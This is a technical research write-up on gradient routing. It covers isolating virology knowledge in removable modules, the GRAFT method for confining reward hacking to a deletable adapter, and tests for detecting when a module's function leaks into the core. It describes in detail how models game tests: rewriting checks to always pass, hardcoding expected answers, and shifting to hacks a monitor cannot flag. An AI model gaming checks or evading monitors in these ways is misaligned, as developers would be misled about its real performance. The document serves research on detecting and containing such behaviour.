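Routing by label lets the core learn general behaviour while virology examples update only the module. Ward and colleagues use a similar scheme in reinforcement learning. Labels are harder to assign in post-training than in pretraining, because one conversation can move from a cough to how a virus enters cells. Some missing labels may be tolerable, since GRAM kept its separation when half of its pretraining data had no label, but its training included labelled batches throughout.

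A developer could imitate this by mixing some labelled pretraining text into post-training and applying the usual masks to it. Feng and colleagues tried simpler mixing, without modules or masks. In their 135-million-parameter models, adding 1% of general text to the second stage helped the models retain what they learned in that stage through the third. The benefit was weaker at 1 billion parameters.

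*Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) suggests that restricting gradients does not have to make post-training less effective. In its method, the loss on the new task trains only the upper half of a network, while the lower half is trained separately to reconstruct features. This worked at least as well as ordinary post-training and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. However, the method divides the network by depth, so it would not keep virology in a module.

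Developers could also post-train the core with the modules off and reattach them afterwards. The core should then not come to depend on the modules. But the modules couldn't absorb any unlabelled virology in the data, so the core would learn from it in full. A module might also work less well with a core that has changed since the two trained together.

Training everything without a mask is simplest, but in the toy model weight decay alone moved a function into the core. A company could instead fine-tune a complete copy of a data-filtered model for each restricted subject, so that the subjects share no parameters. When Roland and colleagues tested this, it isolated the subjects about as well as GRAM did but required five full models.

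Changing the order of training may be more practical. A company could post-train the core on data without virology, freeze it, and train the virology module last. The module would get less training than one trained throughout pretraining, but the core would never train on the module's data. This protection would last until the company next updated the core.

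## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour a module is meant to hold?

A module can hold a rewarded behaviour well enough that deleting the module removes nearly all of that behaviour, if a mask controls the updates throughout training. The main evidence comes from GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which Ward and colleagues developed to contain reward hacking. It worked in most of their experiments, but it could reduce the model's useful skill, and in one setting the model still hacked at a rate of about 60% after the deletion.

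### How reward pushes on a boundary

Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model either hacks a task or solves it honestly, and hacks with probability p. The average push towards hacking is proportional to

p(1 − p)(r_hack − r_honest)

where the r terms are the average rewards for each choice. Without a mask, this push acts on every parameter that affects the choice, in the core as well as in the module. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model hacks half the time and about 0.01 when it hacks 99% of the time. A module that already makes hacking almost certain therefore shields the core, because there is little left to learn. If the module holds only a weak habit, or the model finds a more profitable hack, the pressure on the core continues.

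*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game that makes hacks easy to count. The model might have to reach 98 using 44, 19 and 35 once each. It returns two files, its answer and a copy of the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the answer passes that copy. A hack is an attempt that passes this test without solving the original problem, for example because the model rewrote the test to accept anything.

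Current models still hack occasionally. On a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, the hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and in double figures for several other companies' models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that the obvious remedy, penalising hacks flagged by a monitor that reads each attempt, often failed with realistic monitors. Simulated monitors of similar accuracy that made random errors worked as well or better, because a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones.

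Cloud and colleagues had already tried using labels to route updates instead of to change the reward. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid and was meant to end at a diamond rather than a ghost. The training process could tell the two apart only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. With an ordinary penalty, the agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones otherwise. With routing, ghost episodes under oversight updated one expert and diamond episodes updated another. Using only the diamond expert gave useful behaviour even when just 1% of squares were under oversight. However, the network was tiny, and they warned that in harder tasks the part left after removing an expert might not behave coherently.

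### Two adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two small MLPs beside the existing MLP in every layer. One belongs to the sacrificial adapter, which is the module. The other belongs to the retained adapter, which forms the core together with the frozen model. The monitor determines only which adapter trains on an attempt.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
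|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | Both | Sacrificial, at double strength |
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Anchor task | Retained | Retained |

A flag doesn't lower the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by evading the monitor. To keep it that way, flagged attempts count double for the sacrificial adapter. If the mask only halved the number of parameters learning from flagged hacks, the model would learn unflagged hacks faster than flagged ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty. The optimiser also needs a small change, because Adam would otherwise cancel much of the doubling.

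The underlying algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two flagged hacks and an honest success each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75. The retained adapter learns only from the honest attempts, which score 0.25 above and 0.75 below that average, so its training would mostly discourage failed attempts. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, so the honest attempts score 0.5 above and 0.5 below it. GRPO then divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, so the push described by p(1 − p) fades more slowly as one behaviour becomes more common.

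Anchor tasks train the model with the sacrificial adapter off, which is the form users will get. Without them, the retained adapter would never be directly trained to work alone. Ideally, an anchor task resembles the main task but has no loophole.

### The number game with an 8-billion-parameter model

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' game, with ordinary programming problems as the anchor. They first fine-tuned it on Khalifa and colleagues' examples, about 1% of which contained hacks, so that it would start exploring hacks early. Afterwards it hacked on 4.7% of problems. The model could hack by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number must appear once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor flagged every replaced test and nothing else. They ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each comparison method with three.

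Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test and instead removed the number rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking and might well have released the model.

Under GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After Ward and colleagues deleted the sacrificial adapter, the model hacked in 1.6% of attempts, less than before the reinforcement learning began. On a version of the game without loopholes, it solved 79% of problems, up from 60%. When they trained the same two adapters without routing and deleted one, the model solved about as many problems but still hacked in roughly 22% of attempts. Most of the reduction in hacking therefore came from the routing rather than from deleting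 half of the new parameters.

This is good evidence that a module can contain a hack that the reward strongly favours. But the unflagged kinds of hack never became common under GRAFT, so the monitor in effect flagged nearly all the hacks the model was learning, which gave the mask close to perfect labels.

Ward and colleagues also compared GRAFT with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards. In the main experiment, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When only half of the prompts had a loophole, it did as well as GRAFT on both hacking and honest performance, even though its learning rate had not been tuned separately.

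The module seems to have learned something more general than a single trick. Ward and colleagues tested the trained model on two other programming benchmarks with similar loopholes.

| Model | HumanEval: hacks | HumanEval: honest performance | LeetCode: hacks | LeetCode: honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
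| GRAFT, module deleted | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly hacked by writing the visible test's expected answers into its code, which was impossible in the number game. Deletion removed this hack as well. However, in four of five further versions of the prompts, which looked less like the training game, the model hacked about as often as before reinforcement learning, even with both adapters on.

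### Hacks that the monitor never flags

Six small environments with a 135-million-parameter model are a harder test of the boundary, because in some of them the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a reward of 1 for the right answer. On colour questions it also earns 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the monitor does not detect "indeed".

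Penalising the flagged words taught the model to say "indeed" every time. Across all six environments, penalties and filtering left mostly hacks the monitor could not detect. GRAFT had the lowest hack rate after deletion, and honest performance was better than before training. In some environments, the hack rate after deletion started to fall only once the reward had levelled off, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the reward looked stable could be left with more hacking after deletion.

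Here the anchor was the same task, with only the retained adapter on and a penalty for flagged hacks. This partly exposed the core to the monitor, so the penalty might explain part of the effect credited to GRAFT. That is less likely because Ward and colleagues still found no hacking after deletion when they used prompts without loopholes as anchors. In that version, however, the anchors themselves could have produced the gains in honest performance.

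They also lowered the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged, from all of them to a half, a quarter and a tenth. GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did at every level, though often with worse honest performance. At the lowest level, the hack rate often fell much further than simple counting would predict. Out of ten hacks, the one flagged hack gives the sacrificial adapter two units of learning, and the nine unflagged hacks give each adapter nine, so the sacrificial adapter ends with 11 units and the other with 9. If the adapters were interchangeable, like the two parameters in the earlier toy model, deleting the sacrificial one would leave 9 of the 20 units, or 45% of the habit.

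In an arithmetic task, the model earned extra reward for the same four words. GRAFT worked when the monitor caught only answers containing "indeed", but it failed when Ward and colleagues reversed which hacks the monitor could detect. The trained model then hacked at a rate of about 60%. Similar reversals in two other environments did little harm, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks.

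The share of missed hacks at the start of training can't be the whole explanation, because it would have been about 80% in the reversed arithmetic task and was about the same in the questions about bananas and other objects, where GRAFT succeeded. The outcome probably depends on which hacks become common during training and whether learning one flagged word also makes the unflagged ones more likely. A developer can't easily check either in advance, because both involve hacks that the monitor misses.

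### Recorded hacks and a 32-billion-parameter model

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, without reinforcement learning. The attempts came from the dataset in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which was built from 331 tasks with exploitable tests. Half of the attempts were hacks, and a random fifth of the hacks were labelled. GRAFT trained only the sacrificial adapter on the labelled hacks and trained both adapters on almost everything else.

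They then gave the model 99 new tasks, along with a prompt that explicitly told it to find a way around the intended solution.

| Model | Tasks hacked when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Untrained | About 30% |
| Trained with every hack filtered out | About 30% |
| Both adapters trained without routing, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT, module deleted | 0% |

The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered one. Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true hacking rate of a few per cent. But the gap between 0% and 80% is too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

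The gap between 0% and 30% is odder, because a boundary that merely kept hacking out of the core should give the same result as perfect filtering. The retained adapter may have learned to counteract the sacrificial adapter. Both were active during the honest examples, where the sacrificial adapter's tendency to hack would have made the predictions worse, and the retained adapter could reduce that error by correcting for it. That correction would remain after the sacrificial adapter was deleted. Cloud and colleagues worried about a similar effect in their model of tree stories, but nobody has tested for it here. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction to hack may not be desirable, since the model is then failing to do what the user asked.

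Without the special prompt, the benefit of GRAFT is hard to see. Nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

### Why unflagged hacks teach the core so little

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the core learns less from unflagged hacks than counting updates would predict.

The model may largely stop trying unflagged hacks because they add little reward once the module earns it with a flagged one. Training then has little to reinforce. This explanation fits the number game, where the unflagged kinds of hack never spread. It cannot explain the Qwen3-32B result, because the recorded attempts were fixed in advance. It also cannot explain the small environments where the model kept producing unflagged hacks.

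Inoculation is another candidate. Both adapters are on when the model computes its loss, so if the module already makes an unflagged hack likely, training on that hack produces a smaller update. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this effect. The method trains an adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, freezes it, attaches it while a second adapter learns the real task, and then discards it. The frozen adapter lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, as expected if it already accounts for part of the data.

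Ward and colleagues tried a frozen adapter of this kind on Qwen3-32B, and it did worse than GRAFT. They conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results. However, GRAFT's module also kept learning from unlabelled hacks, so it may have become a better inoculator. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of inoculation from that of absorption.

Absorption would mean the module takes a larger share of each update because it already has features for hacking. In SGTM, relative gradient sizes gave some support for this. In exploratory runs in the small environments, gradient norms did not differ strongly between adapters, and Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak.

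The type of adapter also seems to matter, since LoRA adapters were worse than the small MLPs at confining hacking to the module meant to hold it. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix. If each could make any change to that matrix, they would receive identical gradients from every unflagged attempt, as in the two-parameter model but with matrices in place of a and b. MLP adapters have their own neurons, so an adapter whose neurons already respond to hacking can receive a different update from one whose neurons do not. This makes absorption possible, but it doesn't show how much of it occurs.

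### Useful skill in the part that gets deleted

Honest attempts also update both adapters, so the model may store part of its new skill in the module and lose it when the module is deleted. In the four programming tests where the hacking habit did not transfer, deletion removed almost no hacking but still lowered honest performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Anchor tasks limit this loss by training the core on its own. When Ward and colleagues left them out of the six small environments, honest performance fell to near zero in two and below the untrained model's level in another. In the number game the anchors made no significant difference, as the model solved 78% of problems without them and 79% with them. Ward and colleagues suspect the anchors would have mattered there too in a longer run.

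Anchors do not help if the model never attempts the main task honestly. In a sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the list unsorted, but only on some prompts. When Ward and colleagues made these prompts hard to tell apart from the others, the model copied every list, so there were no sorted lists to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it changed what the model tried. GRAFT does not change the reward, which protects it against evasion of the monitor, but it therefore cannot get the model to do a task honestly when the reward overwhelmingly favours hacking.

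A developer can combine the two approaches, using some monitors to set penalties and others to route updates. This makes most sense when the developer trusts one monitor much more than another.

### A boundary with the mask on throughout

Ward and colleagues created the module at the start of training and enforced its boundary at every update, so GRAFT does not test whether a boundary from pretraining survives reinforcement learning without routing. A company would face that situation if it took a model with a virology module and rewarded good answers to biology questions.

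The run that left 22% hacking can't fill this gap because it had no routing, so neither adapter was ever a module. A closer test would establish the boundary first, then remove the mask, keep rewarding the same behaviour and only then delete the module. The number game gives some reason to doubt that the boundary would hold. With both adapters on, the model hacked in at most 38% of attempts, and if the rate was similar across prompts, p(1 − p) was still 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Hacking was far from certain even with the module on, so without the mask the reward could have kept training the core to hack wherever hacking earned more reward than an honest attempt.

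The monitors were also simpler than those a company would use. They were fixed rules with blind spots that the researchers chose. The reinforcement learning covered only tasks with a single reply. A language model used as the monitor might miss hacks that have little in common with the ones it catches, and then less of what the module learned would apply to the missed ones.

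## How could erosion of a boundary be detected?

A developer can detect erosion by switching the module off before and after each stage of later training and comparing the remaining core with a data-filtered model that went through the same stage. If the core's advantage over the data-filtered model on target data has grown, some of the function has probably crossed the boundary. This comparison can miss knowledge that the core holds but can't use without the module, so the developer also needs a relearning test, at least before release.

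### The core's share of a function

The test uses target text that no stage of training included, such as a set of recent virology papers. The developer measures the loss on it three times: with the module on, with the module off, and for the data-filtered reference model. The core's share of the function is then

share = (reference loss − module-off loss) / (reference loss − module-on loss)

The share is 0 when the core predicts virology papers no better than the reference does, and 1 when the module adds nothing. The numbers in this table are invented.

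| Situation | Reference | Module on | Module off | Core's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.95 | 8% |
| After, the function has spread | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 50% |
| After, every model has learned some biology | 2.75 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 11% |
| After, every model is worse at scientific papers | 3.30 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 43% |

In the second row, the module-off loss has fallen from 2.95 to 2.70, and the share has risen from 8% to 50%. The full model's loss is the same, so ordinary evaluations of it would not reveal the change.

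The last two rows show why the reference must receive the same later training. In the third row, the module-off loss has also fallen to 2.70, but the reference has improved by the same amount, so the core mostly learned what any model would have learned from the new data. The old reference loss of 3.00 would have given a share of 43% and caused a false alarm. In the fourth row, chat training has made every model worse at predicting papers. The real share is 43%, because the reference's loss has risen much more than the module-off loss. The old reference would have given 0% and falsely reassured the developer, because the module-off loss has risen slightly.

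Developers should report the three losses along with the share. If the module forgets some virology and the module-on loss rises from 2.40 to 2.70, the share goes from 8% to 17% even though the core has not changed.

A share of 50% also doesn't mean that the core holds half of the knowledge, because the first reductions in loss are much easier to achieve than the last. Roland and colleagues deal with this in their compute ratio by fitting the ordinary model's loss after s training steps with

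L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

and inverting the curve. Suppose that s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 2.40. It would have reached 3.00 after 11% of its training, 2.95 after 13% and 2.70 after 31%. Measured in training steps, the core's share in the first two rows rises from 2% to 22%. Either scale can reveal a change, provided that the developer uses the same one throughout.

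If the later data include virology, the core can be compared with a reference model trained on that virology text or with one trained without it. The first comparison shows whether the core has more virology knowledge than it would have gained from that text anyway. The second shows all the virology knowledge the core has beyond what general data provide. The second is safer for access control, since users can misuse the knowledge wherever it came from.

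### When there is no reference model

A reference model requires another full pretraining run, though one model trained without any of the restricted subjects can serve as the reference for every module. A company that can't afford this could copy its modular model just before the later training stage, delete the module from the copy, train both models in the same way and use the copy as the reference. If the original's core ends up better at virology than the copy, training with the module attached has probably moved some of the module's virology ability into the core.

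This comparison needs only one extra run of the later stage, but it can't detect what the core had learned before the copy was made. It can also miss a small transfer, because the copy has no module to absorb any virology in the new data, so its core may learn more from that data than the original's core does.

A neighbouring subject can serve as a control that takes even less work. If the module-off loss falls by 0.25 on virology papers and by 0.20 on immunology papers, most of the improvement is probably general. Both sets of papers should have the same format, as in Roland and colleagues' experiments. The comparison also assumes that the new data would have helped with both subjects equally, which the developer can't check without a reference.

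A company could also run its whole training process on a small modular model and a small data-filtered one, and compare them. GRAM stayed close to data filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so a small pair is a reasonable guide to pretraining. There is no similar evidence that small models predict how much a boundary erodes after pretraining.

### How ablation can mislead

Switching off one part of a network can change what the other parts do. Researchers have repeatedly found that when they remove an important component, later components make up for some of the loss, an effect they call self-repair. In the language model GPT-2 Small, for example, "backup" attention heads seemed to take over when the main ones were removed. In the most systematic of the earlier studies, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

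Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already counteract the removed component in the intact model. On their account, removing that component takes away the signal they were opposing, so they appear to start compensating even though their behavior hasn't changed.

They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in those neurons by a "dose" λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions followed

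E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and for 52 of those it was negative, meaning that they opposed the main neurons. A component that switched on only in an emergency would stay level and then jump. Instead, straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

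This is good evidence for one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues did not test longer outputs, or modules designated in advance.

They also show that setting a component to zero does not necessarily remove its signal. If m is the average of a neuron's activity on a true statement and its false twin, and Δ is the twin's activity minus the original's, then fixing the activity at v gives a dose of

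λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m is 3, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3, a much stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. The dose also varies between statements because m and Δ do.

Setting the output to zero is a less arbitrary choice for a module, since users without access to virology will get exactly that version of the model. Self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the missing module, can lead an auditor to underestimate how much the module does in the intact model. It doesn't distort the test for a company that wants to withhold virology, because the company needs to know what the model can do without the module, including through compensation.

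The greater danger for access control is that the core holds more of the module's knowledge than it appears to when the module is switched off. The core may have learned to counteract the module, as it perhaps did in GRAFT's largest experiment, and may keep doing so after the module is removed. It may also hold half of a computation that is useless without the other half. GRAM and SGTM train the core to work without modules on general text, but they always run labelled virology text with its module on, so the test switches the module off on the kind of text where the core has been trained least to work without it.

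The developer can check the share by replacing the module's output with its average output on general text instead of with zero. If the two methods give very different losses on virology, the share depends heavily on the method of ablation, and a low share is weak evidence of a clean boundary.

### A high loss with the knowledge still there

A few extreme tokens can also make an average loss high. Suppose 95 of every 100 virology tokens have a loss of 2.5 and the other five have a loss of 12. The average is just under 3.0, about the same as the invented reference, even though the core predicts most tokens nearly as well as the full model.

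Shilov and colleagues reduce this problem by calibration, which adjusts one number for each token in the vocabulary. The fit minimises the loss on target text plus 100 times the loss on general text, so it can't lower the loss on target text by making the loss on general text much higher. They calibrate filtered models in the same way, also using the target text, to keep the comparison fair. Calibration can make the word "virus" more likely in every context, but it can't teach the model which contexts the word belongs in. A developer should therefore calibrate all three models before calculating the share.

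Measuring the loss on individual tokens helps to find extreme values, but the pattern of losses can't distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. In Roland and colleagues' sample sentences, the loss rose mainly on specialist words both when they ablated a GRAM module and when they used MaxEnt, which only suppresses knowledge.

Relearning tests are much better at exposing suppression. After each later stage, the developer deletes the module from a copy, fine-tunes the copy on target text and does the same with the reference. Roland and colleagues train for up to 200 passes over a small sample, at a quarter of the highest learning rate used in pretraining, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. This shows how much an attacker could gain from that sample. Shilov and colleagues record the loss throughout fine-tuning, which also shows how fast the function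 returns.

If a model quickly relearns a module's subject with the module off, that is evidence that the boundary has eroded. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the boundary is clean, because it can also happen when the knowledge remains outside the module but is suppressed. The developer should therefore check that the model learns unrelated subjects at a normal speed with the module off.

### Turning the module up gradually

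A module does not have to be fully on or off. When Roland and colleagues scaled the output of a GRAM module, each layer computed

h_out = core(x) + t · module(x)

where t runs from 0 to 1. The score on the module's subject rose steadily with t.

A developer could record this curve before and after a later stage. If the function has spread into the core, the curve will start higher and be flatter. In the earlier model with two parameters, the output is (a + tb)x, where t is the module's strength. When a is 0.05 and b is 0.95, running the module at half strength gives an error of 0.475. When a and b are both 0.5, the error is 0.25.

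The two ends of the curve are the module-on and module-off losses, so they give no information beyond the share. The points between them can show that the core depends on the module. For instance, if performance on virology suddenly collapses when t falls below 0.8, the core may be relying on the module for one step of a longer computation. If the loss on general text also changes with t, the core has probably come to depend on the module for general ability. But a smooth curve does not rule out a second copy in the core, since both curves in the two-parameter example are smooth.

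Running the module without the trainable part of the core can also help. During GRAFT's training, Ward and colleagues measured hacking with both adapters on, with only the retained one and with only the sacrificial one. This was possible because the frozen model underneath works by itself. By the end, the model hacked with the sacrificial adapter alone but hardly at all with the retained adapter alone. As with REX's experts, this result shows that the module is enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that something else is enough too.

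### Gradients, groups of experts and probes

Before the later stage begins, the developer can run some of the planned data through the model with all masks off and compare the gradient norms of the core and the module. This comparison predicts erosion only weakly. In the two-parameter model, both gradients are a + b − 1, so they are identical whether the core holds 5% of the function or 50%. Weight decay can also move a function without appearing in these gradients. In practice, SGTM's core received large updates from Spanish text while learning little Spanish, and gradient norms in GRAFT did not differ clearly between adapters.

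A developer could take the direction of the updates into account as well by estimating

change in module-off loss ≈ ∇L_off · Δθ

where ∇L_off is the gradient of the module-off loss on virology text with respect to the core's parameters, and Δθ is the change that the planned data would make to them. A negative result predicts that the core will get better at virology. The estimate holds only for small steps, so the developer would have to repeat it during training.

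In a mixture-of-experts model without designated modules, the developer first has to choose which experts to switch off. Wang and colleagues found that a single example was enough to choose a useful group of experts in EMO, and that a simple ranking by router weights worked about as well as Easy-EP, a more complex method. In a standard model, Easy-EP did better than the simple ranking when they kept larger groups, so a change in that model's score could partly reflect how the developer chose the experts.

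It is important to switch off the same experts before and after later training. If a new group is chosen after that training, it will tend to include any experts that have since picked up the function, and the test will miss that the function has moved. Comparing the old group with the new one would show which experts have changed roles.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, such as which family of viruses a passage is about. The module has to be off during probing, because otherwise the probe may pick up information that the module has just written into the residual stream. The reference needs a probe as well, because a passage that mentions influenza already reveals the family. Only accuracy above the reference's suggests that the core has learned something extra, and even then the core may not use that information. Neither Shilov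 and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues tried probes, so it is hard to say how well probes would track erosion.

### Changes inside a module that looks the same

A module can look stable as a whole while its contents change. Suppose an expert has two neurons with importance scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If the neurons swap scores, the expert's total score is still 1.

Zhou and colleagues found changes of this kind during pretraining. Between successive checkpoints of OLMoE, the ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. In OpenMoE, the figures were 0.92 and 0.84. In many periods, the neuron ranking also changed considerably while the router's choices hardly changed. After supervised fine-tuning, neither ranking changed much, so the problem may be smaller in late post-training. But the study used broad measures of importance, and its models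 had no enforced modules.

For a module, the equivalent would be losing one part of virology to the core while taking in something unrelated. The module's size and overall activity might stay the same, and so might the core's average share of virology. Suppose the core holds 8% of each of four equally large parts of virology, and after later training it holds 32% of one part and none of the others. The average is still 8%, but that one part might be laboratory methods. Developers should therefore calculate the core's share separately for the parts they most want to contain.

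### How large a change should count

To estimate how noisy the test is, the developer can train a second data-filtered model with another random seed and test it as if it were the module-off model. Its true share is zero, so any other result is noise. If this is too expensive, the developer can at least repeat the later stage with several seeds, although this leaves out variation from pretraining.

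Few published results are precise enough to support a fine threshold. Roland and colleagues usually ran three seeds and reported 90% intervals. Those intervals leave out the uncertainty in the ordinary model they used as the baseline. With three runs, such an interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with about 0.7 for eight runs. If the share has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the margin is about 8 points with three runs and about 3 with eight. A rise from 8% to 12% could therefore easily be chance, though a rise from 8% to 50% would be obvious.

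The choice of test documents also adds noise. Tokens in one paper resemble each other, so the number of papers matters more than the number of tokens. Running every model on the same papers and taking the difference in loss on each one reduces this noise. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, 900 papers give a standard error of 0.01. That error is less than 2 points of share when the reference and the full model differ in loss by 0.6, but 10 points when they differ by only 0.1. The test therefore works badly for a module that never learned much, as in SGTM's strictest setting.

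How much erosion is acceptable depends on what knowledge the core has, so a precise measurement of the amount can't settle it. Having 8% of a harmless subject in the core is no cause for concern, but 8% of virology might include the most dangerous facts. Roland and colleagues consider loss a strong predictor of task performance but accept that it may be incomplete. If a model is large enough for tests of dangerous knowledge, its developer should also compare the module-off model with the reference on questions and realistic tasks, and base any release decision mainly on those results.

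Such tests are less sensitive than loss. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, one model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A small leak could show up in the loss long before it changed the score, so loss is a better early warning.

For behaviour such as reward hacking, the formula can use rates instead of losses. In GRAFT's number game, the model hacked in 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning, up to 38% with both adapters on, and 1.6% after deletion. Using the 4.7% rate as a rough reference, the core's share is about −9%. A negative share can mean that the core learned to avoid hacking, or that it is still counteracting the deleted module. This calculation is only an illustration, because the reference rate was measured before reinforcement learning.

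### Which tests to run first

A relearning curve is the most informative test, partly because it includes the module-off loss as its first point. The table ranks the tests by what they can establish.

| Test | What it can establish | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning curve, compared with a reference | Whether the core holds more than the reference, including some knowledge it can't yet use | A reference model and several short fine-tuning runs |
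| Core's share after calibration, compared with a reference | How well the core performs the function now | A reference model |
| Core's share, compared with a copy trained without the module | Whether this stage moved the function | One more run of the stage |
| Scaling the module's output | Whether the core depends on the module | A few evaluations |
| Linear probe | Whether the core's activations contain extra information about the subject | Labelled text and a reference model |
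| Losses on individual tokens | Which words account for a change | Almost none |
| Gradient norms | Which parameters the next updates may change | A few backward passes |

To limit compute, a developer could measure the module-off loss and scale the module at every checkpoint, train the copy without the module once per stage, and save the relearning test for models that might be released. The tests that need little compute can justify stopping a training run early, but they are not enough to justify releasing a model.

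### Choosing models by the test

A test becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a company tries 20 ways of post-training, all of which leave the core with a true share of 20%. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of the 20 results will average about 11%. Measuring the selected model again on new text would correct this underestimate.

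New text doesn't help if the selection favours models that do badly with the module off for reasons other than missing knowledge. A core that gives virology terms far too low a probability, or depends on the module for ordinary grammar, can score very well. Training directly against the share would be worse, because Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with shared optimiser records showed that raising the module-off loss is much easier than removing knowledge. Ward and colleagues keep their monitor out of the reward for a similar reason.

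The best protection is to select a model with one test and check it with another. A company might select by share, while requiring good general performance with the module off, and then run a relearning test on the selected model alone. If that model fails and the company tries other recipes until one passes, the relearning test has become part of the selection too, so the final check would need different target text and a different fine-tuning method.
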